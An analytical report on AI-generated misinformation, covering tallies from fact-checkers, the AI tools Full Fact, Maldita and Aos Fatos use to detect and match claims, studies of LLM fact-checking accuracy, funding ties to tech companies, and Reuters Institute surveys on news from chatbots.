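The Aos Fatos figure should be compared with the European average for the whole year, not with December's 16%, which it happens to match. That average was at most about 13%, because October's 12% was a record at the time and no earlier month of 2025 can have been higher. EDMO also counts articles, whereas Nalon counted claims, so if ten organisations debunk the same fake video, EDMO counts it ten times. AI fakes may cross borders more easily than a false claim about one country's pensions, because pictures need little or no translation, and that would push EDMO's share up.

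The definitions of AI content also differ. EDMO counts anything created or manipulated with AI. In a guide for the 2024 European elections, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network called content AI-generated if an AI system had created it (EFCSN, 2024). It called content digitally altered if someone had significantly changed its original message, including with AI tools. If someone used AI to add a flag to a real photograph of a politician, the picture would be AI content under EDMO's definition but only digitally altered under EFCSN's. Digitally altered content was more common than AI-generated content in 2024, so the choice of definition could considerably change how much misinformation is counted as AI content.

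A report by EU analysts instead counts organised manipulation campaigns. The analysts found more than 500 in 2025, of which 147 used AI, up from 41 in 2024, according to Radio Kraków's *Raport UE lawinowy wzrost dezinformacji z użyciem AI*. That is nearly 30%, but a campaign may include thousands of posts, and it counts as using AI even if only some of them do.

### Where the tallies agree

In Britain, AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of what Full Fact checks, according to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026). The annual figures and the most recent European and British ones compare as follows:

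| Fact-checker | 2024 | 2025 | Latest in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aos Fatos, Brazil | 7% | 16% | |
| Lupa, Brazil | 4.6% | 25% | |
| BOOM, India | about 10% | 20% | |
| EDMO, Europe | | at most about 13% | 15% (September) |
| Full Fact, Britain | | | nearly 25% (October) |

The three organisations with figures for both years all found that the AI share at least doubled. Two work in Brazil and one in India, and each chooses its own claims to check, so it is very likely that AI-made falsehoods actually became more common in both countries in 2025. But interest in AI was growing everywhere at the same time, which may have influenced the claims all three chose.

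In every tally, at least three quarters of the checked falsehoods did not involve AI. Full Fact warns in its latest annual report that people mislead more often by misusing genuine information than by making something up, according to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026). During the war on Iran, for instance, old and unrelated photographs circulated as pictures of destruction in Tel Aviv, Dubai and Riyadh.

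### How much harm the fakes could do

The AI share also doesn't measure how harmful the content is. In September 2026, EDMO's members found AI videos that appeared to show Ukrainians being forced into the army. They also found fake footage of floods in Nepal and a volcano in Indonesia, which people probably shared to earn money from views. Both kinds count equally in the tally.

Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, produced with the University of Westminster, assesses 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered content that circulated in Britain between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers judged 94 to be substantively false or misleading. Using a model of how false information leads to harm, they found that 46 of the 112 (41%) had substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific consequences, such as unrest, damage to health or losses from scams, and that the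 other 66 had little or none.

These judgements are about potential harm, so they do not show that the 46 items hurt anyone. The researchers also say the 112 items are not an exhaustive sample. If they were typical of what Full Fact checks, about one in ten of its checks (41% of just under a quarter) would concern AI content with serious potential for harm. That share does not capture how much harm each item could do, and a single item that sets off a riot would matter more than hundreds of low-risk fakes.

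### Whether AI makes misinformation worse

Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, told the conference there was a danger of reaching a point where "no one believes anything they'd read or see or hear anywhere". He writes in his foreword to the annual report by Full Fact (2026) that some people who spread falsehoods only want to create enough uncertainty that trust in all information breaks down, so they do not need anyone to believe a particular claim.

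The conference article also recommends an essay arguing that AI's effect on elections may be overblown. That argument is compatible with the claim that AI makes people doubt genuine footage, since AI could do that without changing any election result, but the two claims need different evidence.

A fake's effect on an election depends on how many voters see it and how many of those change their vote because of it. If, to use invented numbers, 10% of voters see a fake video and 1% of them switch, one voter in a thousand has changed sides, which could decide only a very close race. Sceptics who doubt that AI is a serious threat to elections need data from the platforms showing that exposure is low, or concentrated among people who have already made up their minds. To show that the threat is serious, researchers would need experiments in which an AI video changes more minds than the same claim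 shown to other people with a miscaptioned old photograph. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that a persuasive AI fake has only replaced a persuasive fake of the older kind.

Researchers who studied the Dutch election of October 2025 found relatively little AI content, but some deepfake posts attracted 23 times as much engagement as standard political content, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026). That figure describes only some of the deepfakes, and the most successful posts of any kind far outperform the average. If one post in a thousand were a deepfake with 23 times the usual engagement, deepfakes would receive only about 2% of all engagement. Engagement also includes people mocking a fake or complaining about it. The researchers concluded that the election had remained fundamentally fair.

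Before Hungary's April 2026 election, EDMO's members documented fake videos of the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, and an AI-generated picture of a huge crowd supporting Viktor Orbán. These examples show that campaigners and their supporters used AI, but not that it changed how people voted.

In another 2026 study, which surveyed 27,000 people in the 27 EU countries, participants rated nearly half of AI-generated headlines as mostly or completely real, according to ThreatCluster's *AI-Generated Disinformation Threatens Information Integrity on International Fact-Checking Day* (2026), a summary of a Euronews story. This number is hard to interpret on its own, because AI-written headlines can be true and people also believe many false headlines written by humans.

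### Whether people will stop believing what is real

To support Morris's fear, researchers would have to show that people are losing confidence in accurate information. They could show AI fakes to a random half of the participants in an experiment, then ask everyone to judge a mix of real and fake videos. They would need to report the results for real videos separately, because believing fewer fakes would be an improvement.

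Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people believe 80% of real videos and 40% of fake ones. After months of fakes, and of warnings about fakes, they believe only 60% and 20%. They now catch more fakes, but if 95 out of every 100 videos they see are real, the number they judge correctly falls from 79 to 61. When most footage is genuine, general suspicion leads people to reject more additional real videos than fake ones. Fact-checkers and journalists could therefore make the problem worse by exaggerating how much of what people see is AI-generated.

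One clear case of the kind Morris describes came in March 2026, when false reports spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead, and people dismissed real footage of him as AI-generated. EDMO calls this "reverse disinformation". A tally of AI-made content would not normally include this case because the footage was genuine, even though the claim that it was AI-generated would hardly have been credible before AI video existed. The tallies may therefore understate AI's influence.

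One case does not show that trust is collapsing. Full Fact also cites a YouGov poll of British adults from the end of March 2026. Only 3% found it very easy to tell whether a video was genuine or AI-generated, and 80% were concerned about political misinformation. Of those concerned, 48% said it had affected their trust in political institutions over the past year and 27% said it had affected their likelihood of voting. Gulf Today reported the 48% as nearly half the public, but it is about 38% of all adults.

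The poll asked about political misinformation in general, most of which is probably not made with AI, and people are not very good at identifying what changed their own trust. It was also taken at a single point in time, so it cannot show a decline. Respondents still trusted some sources more than others, which people who believed nothing would not do. More of them trusted government department websites to provide reliable information than distrusted them, whereas only 8% trusted social media platforms.

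The sceptical view of AI's effect on elections looks better supported so far than Morris's prediction, because none of these studies shows that AI fakes changed a result or that belief in genuine information has fallen. But Morris is worried about the future, and the Netanyahu case shows how his prediction could come true. Repeating the same poll every year, with questions about specific real videos, would test it much better than counting more fakes.

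### Emotion and trusted messengers

Jiménez Cruz argued at the conference that false stories spread because they appeal to emotion, and she doubts that fact-checkers can tell equally engaging stories. Her argument applies to falsehoods of every kind, whether or not they were made with AI. If she is right, how someone made a picture may matter less than the story it supports. This fits EDMO's account of December 2025, when the claim that Muslims were attacking Christmas markets spread through misleading videos as well as AI-generated content. Similar claims circulate every Christmas.

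AI still makes a difference, because a person who wants a picture of a burning Christmas tree can now generate one instead of having to find one. EDMO points out that AI can produce emotional and realistic fakes quickly and cheaply, and that platforms reward such content with money. Both explanations could be right, since emotion may create demand for fakes while AI can make them cheaper to produce.

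Jiménez Cruz proposes that fact-checkers work more through community figures and influencers whom people already trust. This makes sense, since someone who distrusts journalists is unlikely to read a fact-checker's website, however good its evidence, but might listen to a local doctor or a popular YouTuber. Fact-checkers would lose some control over the message, though, and an influencer who gets a correction wrong could spread a new error to a large audience. Influencers who are paid for views also have a reason to prefer the more exciting version of a story.

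Fact-checkers could test the proposal fairly easily. They could choose 40 similar communities, ask trusted local figures in 20 of them to share a correction, publish it as usual in the other 20, and survey both groups about the claim. The survey should also include some true claims, to check that the messengers haven't just taught people to doubt everything.

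## How fact-checkers use AI to find and check claims

Full Fact, Maldita and Aos Fatos use AI mainly to choose what to check and to notice when someone repeats a claim they have already checked. Full Fact describes its system in the most detail. On a typical weekday the system processes about a third of a million sentences, and more than 40 fact-checking organisations in 30 countries use it, according to Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025). The work goes through these steps:

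1. Software collects articles, posts and broadcasts, and turns speech into text.
2. It splits the text into sentences.
3. Claim detection picks out the sentences that someone could check and labels them by type and topic.
4. Claim matching compares them with claims that fact-checkers have already examined.
5. The software ranks the claims by how much they seem worth checking, or by how much harm they could do.
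6. A fact-checker chooses a claim, investigates it and reaches a verdict.
7. The organisation publishes the verdict with its evidence.

### Collecting speech and sorting sentences

Full Fact monitors newspapers, television, radio, online video, social media and the official record of Parliament. Suppose an MP tells a radio presenter, "The hospital waiting list has doubled since 2019. It will double again by 2030." The software transcribes this and stores each sentence separately, so the second no longer shows what "it" refers to. *The UK’s fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections* (Nyariki, 2025) describes a dashboard that links claims to the original clip or post, so a fact-checker can recover the context.

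Maldita gets much of its material from the public. People send suspicious content to a chatbot on a messaging app, and journalists review and tag each submission, according to Pérez in *Maldita.es is using AI to support complex fact-checking*. This brings in rumours from private groups that media monitoring can't reach, but only if someone in the group is suspicious enough to report them.

Full Fact's claim detector is based on BERT, a 2018 Google model for interpreting text rather than writing it. Engineers trained it further on examples that people had labelled by type, such as claims about quantities, claims about cause and effect, and predictions. The detector would probably label the MP's first sentence as a claim about a quantity and the second as a prediction. Full Fact discards predictions because nobody can verify them yet. According to Full Fact, labelling cuts the volume from hundreds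 of thousands of sentences to tens of thousands. A separate program, trained on 10,000 labelled articles, sorts the material into 17 topics such as health and education.

During the 2024 British election, Full Fact also ran the classifier on the parties' manifestos, and the results suggest it may be sensitive to wording. Full Fact's *The AI Election* (2024) counts 576 predictions in Labour's 1,602 sentences (36%) but only 70 in the Liberal Democrats' 1,187 (6%). The Conservatives, Greens and Plaid Cymru were all between 24% and 32%. Manifestos are largely promises about the future, so the Liberal Democrats probably made more predictions than the classifier found. They may have written more of their promises as bullet points without the word "will", which the classifier might not have recognised as predictions.

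A specialised classifier can still be better than a general LLM at finding claims worth checking. *MultiCW* (2026) compared three models trained for claim detection with 15 general LLMs, using 123,722 texts in 16 languages, and the trained models consistently did better. However, the LLMs' prompts included no examples of what counts as worth checking, and adding a few might have narrowed the gap.

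General models, by contrast, can take in a long document at once. Full Fact has started using them to find passages in health videos that make specific claims, give advice or use emotive language. In one popular two-hour podcast, the tool found the section with serious misinformation about vaccines, so fact-checkers did not have to listen to the whole recording.

### Recognising a repeated claim

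Politicians and newspapers often repeat a claim after a fact-checker has shown it to be misleading. If software detects the repetition, the fact-checker can ask for a correction straight away, without researching the claim again. When several MPs repeated a misleading claim about migrant numbers, Full Fact used its tool to find the repeats and asked the MPs to correct the record.

In *Searching News Media for Repeated Claims*, Corney (2022) defines two claims as a match if they have the same truth conditions, meaning that they are true in exactly the same circumstances. "The waiting list is twice as long as it was in 2019" matches the MP's statement even though the wording differs. But "The waiting list has doubled in five years" refers to a different period in 2026 than it did in 2024, so repeating the same words can make a new claim.

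To compare two sentences, a program uses a language model to convert each one into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then measures how closely the two vectors *a* and *b* point in the same direction, usually by their cosine similarity, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if the sentences are unrelated.

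Full Fact found that comparing claims by their vectors often confused different people or places. "Crime has risen in Leeds" and "Crime has risen in Leicester" have almost the same meaning apart from the city, so their vectors are close together. The engineers added software that identifies names and places. The system also uses BM25, a standard search formula that gives more weight to rare words that two texts share. A small neural network combines these measurements into a probability that the claims match. Volunteers labelled thousands of pairs of claims to help train it.

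Full Fact calls the combined tool "far more accurate" than vectors alone but gives no figure. More recently, it has added a generative model, which needs far fewer labelled examples and so is easier to adapt to other languages.

Text matching does little to catch a fake photograph that reappears with a new caption. This limitation matters more as fact-checkers deal with more AI-made pictures and videos. Maldita has built a system that matches images, videos and voice messages as well as text. JournalismAI's *Maldita.es* reports that Maldita's engineers had to use different models for different kinds of data because people submit screenshots and very long forwarded messages, which are much messier than the material used to train most models. They could not test the system on the full dataset, and poor records of earlier tests made it hard to tell whether a bad result came from the model or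 the data.

### Precision, recall and ranking

Engineers usually judge a claim detector by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are worth checking, and recall is the share of all sentences worth checking that the detector flags.

In the following invented example, 1% of a million sentences deserve checking. The detector finds 90% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

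| | Worth checking | Not worth checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 90%, and the detector classifies about 95% of all sentences correctly. But precision is only 9,000 / 58,500, or about 15%, so more than five out of six flagged sentences waste a fact-checker's time. Unsuitable sentences outnumber suitable ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on the unsuitable ones produces many false alarms.

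This makes test results easy to misread. Half the texts in the *MultiCW* collection are worth checking. On a test with that balance, the same detector would have a precision of 95%, with only five wrong flags for every 90 correct ones. The number of claims a tool finds can also mislead. Full Fact's *Bad information ruins lives* (2021) credits AI with a thousandfold increase in detected claims, but that figure doesn't show how many were worth checking.

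At Full Fact's current volume, a million sentences would arrive in about three weekdays. Reading the 58,500 flagged sentences at five seconds each would take 81 hours, so the order of the list matters a lot. If an editor with time for 100 sentences picked them from the list at random, about 15 would be worth checking. If the software scored each sentence and put the highest scores first, perhaps 80 of the top 100 would be worth checking. Precision for the whole list would still be 15%, but editors wouldn't have to read all of it.

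Claim matching is harder than claim detection because real matches are much rarer. In 2021 Full Fact compared about 100,000 sentences a day with earlier fact checks and found zero to ten matches a day. If the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the non-matching sentences, it would produce about 100 false alerts a day and at most ten genuine ones. So a matching tool has to be much stricter than a claim detector, and a person has to read each match before anyone accuses an MP of repeating a falsehood.

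Full Fact's own evidence that the tools work is mainly examples and usage figures. Fact-checkers used the tools to monitor 12 national elections in 2024. A group of 25 Arabic-speaking organisations found that the tools made monitoring faster and simpler, and fact-checkers have published more than 200 articles about claims they found there with them. These figures are good evidence that fact-checkers find the tools useful, but they don't show what the tools miss.

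### Ranking by likely harm

In the example above, even a perfect detector would leave fact-checkers with 10,000 sentences, but Aos Fatos checked fewer than two claims a day in 2025. Full Fact and Maldita have therefore added a generative model that ranks claims by likely harm. The ranking builds on research by Peter Cunliffe-Jones, the founder of Africa Check. Full Fact also used his model to assess AI-made content in Britain.

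Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, defines harm as an injury that others can verify objectively, such as illness, violence or damage to a business. A false belief or a moment of anger is not enough. The model draws on 250 inaccurate or misleading claims, and on the differences between those that contributed to harm and similar ones that did not. Someone using it asks three questions in turn:

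- Would a person who believes the claim be substantially wrong about what happened? A report that names the wrong type of aircraft but describes a crash correctly would not count.
- Do enough people believe it to cause a particular harm?
- Do those people have the means and the motivation to act on it, now or after hearing it repeatedly?

How many people must believe a claim before it does harm depends on the kind of harm. In 2016 thousands of Americans believed that a Washington pizza restaurant was hiding abused children, and it took only one of them to attack it. A boycott needs thousands of participants to hurt a large company. Some claims can do harm even if nobody believes them, for example by distressing a traumatised person they are about.

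Full Fact's software assesses how wrong a claim is, how believable it sounds and how likely it is to make people act, according to Nyariki. The last two depend on the audience as much as on the wording. A researcher applying these criteria by hand would read the replies to a post and consider who is sharing it. An automated score based mainly on the wording would miss some of this.

The ranking is promising but largely unproven. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison studied the first trial, in 2024, and concluded that the process can help focus limited resources on the most urgent claims. But Cunliffe-Jones acknowledges that it is hard to get different people to apply the criteria consistently, and he wants independent researchers to compare the predictions with what happens. That comparison will be difficult because if a fact check prevents a riot, the prediction of a riot will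 look wrong. The fairest test would use high-scoring claims that nobody had time to check.

A fact-checker who always checked the claims ranked most harmful could also neglect ordinary political claims. For example, a minister who exaggerates the number of new hospitals may not cause any injury that a researcher could verify, but voters still have an interest in knowing the real number.

Maldita.es' *Prebunking at Scale* (2025) describes a joint system that the two organisations are now building for European fact-checkers. The system transcribes short videos on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram and reads their on-screen text. Full Fact's tools extract claims, and Maldita's tool groups them into narratives, such as a series of different claims blaming migrants for crime. The system alerts fact-checkers in the region when a harmful narrative is growing quickly, so they can publish a "prebunk",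 a warning about a false story before most people have come across it.

The first version supported five languages, and the developers planned to expand to more than 20. EFCSN's *Prebunking at Scale* describes the tool as still under development and open only to certified fact-checkers. Prebunking could also backfire if the system wrongly predicts that a rumour will spread, because the warning could introduce it to people who would otherwise never have heard it.

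### Checking and publishing

Once a fact-checker has chosen a claim, the work is fairly traditional. At Full Fact, the fact-checker looks for the source of any statistics, reads the background research and, where appropriate, asks whoever made the claim to respond. AI may help with reverse image searches, which look for earlier copies of a picture. Fact-checkers write the articles themselves, and colleagues review them.

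In one case, Full Fact's software flagged coverage that misreported a study of prostate cancer screening. A fact-checker contacted the study's author, who corrected the report and contacted a newspaper, which then corrected its story. An AI system that compared the newspaper's story only with the uncorrected report might well have found that they agreed.

### Aos Fatos's chatbot and live tools

Aos Fatos also uses AI to get its published checks to readers. It launched the chatbot Fátima in 2019, and the original version attracted more than 75,000 users. That version searched the archive for keywords and replied with links. The newer FátimaGPT, available on WhatsApp, Telegram and Twitter, writes an answer instead. Bruno Fávero of Aos Fatos told Nieman Lab that it finds the archive paragraphs that seem most relevant to the question and sends them, along with the question, to an OpenAI model.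 The reply includes sources and publication dates, because an old article may no longer be right.

Horsbrugh reports in *Aos Fatos using GenAI to surface verified information audiences need* that 94% of the chatbot's answers were adequate in the first weeks of testing. In the other 6%, the chatbot failed to provide an answer that was in the archive. Fávero reported no factual errors. These are good results, but they come from the organisation that built the chatbot, and Horsbrugh doesn't give the number of answers. If there were 300, the true error rate could still be about 1% even though no errors were found. Limiting the model to a trusted archive makes it less likely to invent facts, but it could still combine two accurate paragraphs into a false statement.

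Nalon told the conference that Aos Fatos was also developing Busca Fatos to check live coverage and give audiences context as events happen. Paris Peace Forum's *Fact Match* (2026) describes what may be the same tool under another name. The tool monitors debates, podcasts and interviews, matches statements against Aos Fatos's database, and alerts the journalist or interviewer. Aos Fatos had tested it internally and planned to use it in Brazil's 2026 presidential election. On 23 October, Aos Fatos and the news site Terra checked the last debate before the run-off live, as Terra's *Debate da Globo* (2026) announced, but they could have done so without such a tool.

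Live matching is most useful for claims that politicians repeat often. An interviewer who gets an alert within seconds can challenge the guest while the audience is still listening. But the tool can't assess a claim that isn't in its database, so the absence of an alert doesn't mean a statement is true.

### Tests of models that judge whether a claim is true

Full Fact asks models who is claiming what in an article, or whether two claims mean the same thing, because the text contains the answers. It never asks a model whether a claim is true. Other people do ask chatbots for verdicts, possibly including some of the 12% of British journalists who used AI for verification every month in 2024. Several researchers have tested how well LLMs judge whether claims are true.

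*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) gave five LLMs 61,514 claims in many languages and let them answer "true", "false" or "no verdict". GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73%, but it gave no verdict on 43% of the claims. The accuracy figure must therefore cover only the claims it judged, since a model that skips 43% can't be right about 73% of the total. If the same is true of the other models, the results for all the claims work out as follows:

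| Model | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42% | 15% | 43% |
| GPT-3.5 | 58% | 25% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 32% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 34% | 26% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 34% | 29% | 37% |

GPT-4o was right about fewer claims than GPT-3.5 but made far fewer mistakes, which most fact-checkers would prefer. All five models are now well out of date, so the figures are a poor guide to the accuracy of current chatbots.

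In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna and Yan (2025) tested 15 recent models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checker, had already examined. Standard models did poorly, and versions that reason before answering were hardly better. Web search helped only moderately, even though fact checks were available online. Giving the models PolitiFact's own summaries raised their macro F1 scores by 233% on average.

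F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). Macro F1 averages this score across the possible verdicts, so rare verdicts count as much as common ones. A 233% rise means the score more than tripled. Since the maximum is 1, a model can improve that much only if it starts at 0.3 or lower, so part of the improvement reflects how badly the models did without help.

The summaries presumably also contained or strongly implied PolitiFact's conclusions. If so, the models mainly had to recognise which summary dealt with the claim and repeat its verdict, which is closer to claim matching than to investigation. DeVerna and Yan's result is therefore encouraging for tools like Fátima, which answer from existing checks, but it is much weaker evidence that a model could assess a claim nobody has checked.

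Publishing a fact check doesn't guarantee that chatbots will use it. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several chatbots repeated misinformation when asked about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after Full Fact had written about them. Fact-checkers choose claims that are misleading people, so chatbots probably do worse on these than on everyday questions.

A model can also rely too heavily on the evidence it receives. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, assembled good evidence for 190 claims and then corrupted it in four ways, each at two levels of severity. Llama 3.1 8B got 80% of verdicts right with the original English evidence. After misleading edits, it got only 17% right, far worse than guessing between true and false, apparently because it followed the altered evidence. A fact-checker might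 have been misled too, but could have gone back to the original source. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, so larger models may be harder to mislead.

Shah also had an LLM grade the quality of the reasoning, and those grades fell more slowly than accuracy. An organisation that relied on such grades to monitor an automated fact-checker would underestimate the drop in accuracy.

In February 2025, Full Fact said it kept people in charge mainly because even the most advanced AI did not "come close to human reasoning", though it also mentioned the risk of bias and hallucinations. Models have improved greatly since then, so that argument is now much weaker. The prostate cancer case points to a more lasting reason, which is that the evidence sometimes doesn't exist until someone asks for it. Fact-checkers who accuse a politician of misleading the public also have to answer for the accusation,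 and an organisation can hardly do that if nobody there has examined the evidence.

### Smaller languages

Shah found that corrupted evidence did more damage in languages with less training text. The study used the same number of claims in English, German, Greek and Romanian. Machine-translating the Greek and Romanian claims into English removed much of the difference, but not all of it, so part of the problem seems to be that the model works less well in these languages. The rest may come from translation errors or from the model having less information about Greece and Romania.

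Pablo Pérez Benavente, the lead engineer on Maldita's matching system, said that advanced open models often exist only in English and that their performance in Spanish is "clearly subpar". Spanish has hundreds of millions of speakers, so fact-checkers working in smaller languages probably face more difficulty.

Claim detection seems to transfer across languages better than claim verification. The trained models in *MultiCW* also did well on 27,761 texts in four languages outside the main collection. This makes sense because a sentence with a number and a named institution looks checkable in any language, but deciding whether it is true requires knowledge of the country. A fact-checker in a small country may therefore get useful help finding claims long before a model can be trusted to assess them.

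### Dependence on technology companies

Google paid for much of the development of Full Fact's tools. Its charitable arm, Google.org, supported the work from 2019 to 2025, and seven Google developers volunteered on the team for six months. Google.org's funding for the AI software came to £443,482 in 2024. The only AI sales that Full Fact's *Funding* lists among its larger sources of income that year are £93,474 from ARIJ, an Arab network of investigative journalists. Licence fees from fact-checkers were therefore far from covering the cost.

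In October 2025, Full Fact (2025) announced that Google had cut or not renewed all its support. Full Fact thinks Google did this partly because it felt it needed to please the Trump administration. That is plausible, since Meta had ended its US fact-checking programme that January. Google also stopped funding AAP FactCheck in Australia, according to a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025). But a simpler explanation could also account for these cuts, which is that fact-checking had become less valuable to the companies' business.

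Full Fact cut 11 jobs at the end of 2025, about a quarter of its staff, and is probably publishing fewer fact checks as a result, Tobitt reports. It owns the intellectual property in its tools and can keep developing them. A new £400,000 grant from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation will fund the first year of a project to test chatbots. The project is useful, but the grant doesn't directly replace the money for claim detection and matching.

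Full Fact's total income rose slightly in 2025, to £3.05 million. Google and Google.org still provided about £360,000 of that, so the full effect of the withdrawal should appear in the 2026 accounts. Meta and its British subsidiary gave about £407,000, mostly for checking posts on Meta's platforms outside the United States. Full Fact would face another serious loss if Meta extended its American decision to Britain.

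The other organisations have similar ties. The Google News Initiative supported the programme that funded Maldita's assistant. The initiative and Facebook also helped fund the research behind the harm model. Cunliffe-Jones says the funders had no influence over the research's scope or findings. There is still a conflict of interest, because a model that ranks false claims by harm could affect how much of the content on Google's and Facebook's platforms people consider a problem.

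Fact-checkers also need the companies to help readers find their work. They add a standard label called ClaimReview to their articles so that search engines can identify the claim and the verdict. Google stopped highlighting these fact checks in its search results in 2025, according to Poynter (2025). Full Fact's *Google Search is vandalising the internet* describes a small survey of Full Fact's recent fact checks, in which Google's description suggested the opposite of Full Fact's conclusion in 10–15% of searches.

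Another weakness is that the European prebunking tool depends on videos from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. If a platform made them harder to collect, fact-checkers might mistake missing data for a week with little misinformation. FátimaGPT relies on a service that OpenAI can change or withdraw, whereas anyone can keep running a downloaded copy of BERT, whatever Google decides.

Fávero warns newsrooms against becoming dependent on the platforms again, as many did when they built their audiences on Facebook and then lost half their traffic after it changed its algorithm. Aos Fatos earns some income that depends less on the platforms by selling subscriptions to Escriba, a transcription tool it first built for its own journalists.

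## Surveys of the public

The Reuters Institute's surveys show that people use AI much more than two years ago but are hardly any more comfortable with news made by it. The six-country survey that Felix Simon presented at the March 2026 conference is the *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which he wrote with Rasmus Kleis Nielsen and Richard Fletcher. The Digital News Report covers 48 markets in less depth. For its 2026 edition, published in June, the Institute also asked people who get news from chatbots how often they click through to the original source.

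### How YouGov found the respondents

YouGov, a polling company, ran both surveys online. Between 5 June and 15 July 2025, it questioned about 2,000 people in each of Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. For the Digital News Report, it questioned 97,520 people, about 2,000 in each market, from mid-January to the end of February 2026.

For both surveys, YouGov selected volunteers to match the population in age, gender, region and other traits, then weighted the answers. Because the samples were not random, they have no conventional margin of error, so Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher disregard differences of two percentage points or less.

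People who join online panels also tend to be better educated than average, and graduates are more likely to get news from AI, so both surveys probably overstate the use of chatbots for news somewhat. The problem may be worse in Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco, Peru and Thailand, where YouGov set no quotas for education, according to the Reuters Institute's *Methodology*. But even if the survey overstated use by five points in each of these five markets, the average across all 48 would be only about half a point too high.

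The National Center for AI in Society in Denmark helped pay for the six-country report. Google, which sponsors the Digital News Report, has a clear interest in what people believe about clicking through from search engines and chatbots. The Digital News Report still includes figures on lost search traffic that are unwelcome to Google.

### How many people get news from AI

In the six countries, the share of people who had used generative AI in the past week rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. The share who had used it for news rose from 3% to 6% (about 720 of the 12,000 respondents). Most of that increase came from Japan and Argentina. If news use did not change in the other four countries, it must have risen by about nine points on average in those two to produce the overall increase.

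YouGov repeated the survey between 14 August and 28 September 2026 and added Australia, Finland and Norway, as Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2026), in *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, explain. The original six countries now have three years of figures:

| Six-country average | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used generative AI in the past week | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| Used it for news | 3% | 6% | 9% |
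| News users as a share of all weekly users | 17% | 18% | 18% |

The last row is the ratio of the two rows above it, and it has barely changed. So the use of AI for news has tripled because more people use AI, not because AI users have become more interested in getting news from it. If this continues, growth in news use will slow once most people who want a chatbot have one.

In the Digital News Report survey, weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, and only 1% of respondents called chatbots their main source of news, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). The Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports that use doubled in South Korea, to 14%, and in Greece, to 12%, but did not grow in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Germany, and that the British figure of 4% was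 the lowest of all.

People who get news from chatbots are more likely than average to follow the news closely. The Institute classes 38% of them as "news lovers", who follow the news often and with great interest, compared with 22% of all respondents. In the youngest group, 17% use chatbots for news, compared with 5% in the oldest. Use is also above average on the far left (16%) and far right (15%), probably because people there are more interested in news. For now, chatbots mainly add to the habits of keen news readers, and there is little sign that they bring news to people who had been avoiding it.

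AI agents are less widely used. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 67% of respondents in the 2026 survey of nine countries had not used one in the past week, 14% had used one for a real task and 13% had tried one as an experiment. Most of the news executives polled that January expected agents to have a large effect on the industry, but few readers had started using them to get news by September.

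### Why the 6% and the 10% do not form a trend

The 6% from summer 2025 and the 10% from early 2026 come from different countries, so the difference does not by itself show a rise of four points in about seven months. If 4% of people used chatbots for news in one country and 16% in another, a survey of only the first would report 4%. A survey of both the next year would report an average of 10%, even if nobody had changed their habits.

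The two surveys' figures are not directly comparable. The six-country survey leaves out most of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Southern and Eastern Europe, where the Digital News Report found the fastest growth. They also asked different questions. One survey asked what people had used generative AI for, and the other asked whether standalone chatbots were among their sources of news. The Digital News Report's figure for 2025 was 7%, which the six-country researchers considered in line with their 6%. The safe comparisons are within each series, which rose from 7% to 10% in 48 markets and from 3% to 6% to 9% in six countries.

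The Digital News Report found no growth by February 2026 in three of the six countries, which is slightly hard to reconcile with the three-point rise in the six-country average between summer 2025 and September 2026. The growth may have come after February, or mostly in Argentina, Denmark and Japan.

Each market has a sample of about 2,000, so Denmark counts for as much as India in the 10% figure. The figure is therefore not a share of the world's population, although press reports often call it global.

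### How comfortable people are with AI-made news

In both 2025 and 2026, only 12% of people said they were very or somewhat comfortable with news made entirely by AI. These are the figures for each way of producing news:

| How the news is made | Comfortable, 2025 | Comfortable, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely by AI | 12% | 12% |
| Mostly by AI, with some human oversight | 21% | 19% |
| Mostly by a human, with some help from AI | 43% | |
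| Entirely by a human | 62% | 67% |

In 2025, 62% of respondents were comfortable with news made entirely by a human, so that is a fairer baseline for the other figures than 100%. For news made entirely by AI, the figure was 12%, and adding human oversight raised it to only 21%. Readers seem to care more about who does the work than about who checks it. This is bad news for publishers, because editors in almost every newsroom Ramaa Sharma studied regarded human review as their main protection against AI's errors.

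One reason may be that they doubt the checking happens. In the 2025 survey, 33% thought journalists always or often check what AI produces before publishing it. The figure was 44% in Argentina, 42% in Japan and 25% in Britain. Few respondents have been inside a newsroom, so these answers are poor evidence of what journalists do. The answers vary widely with trust in the news. Of those who strongly trust the news, 57% thought such checks were routine, compared with 19% of those who strongly distrust it. A newspaper that announces its review policy will therefore mostly reassure people who already trust it.

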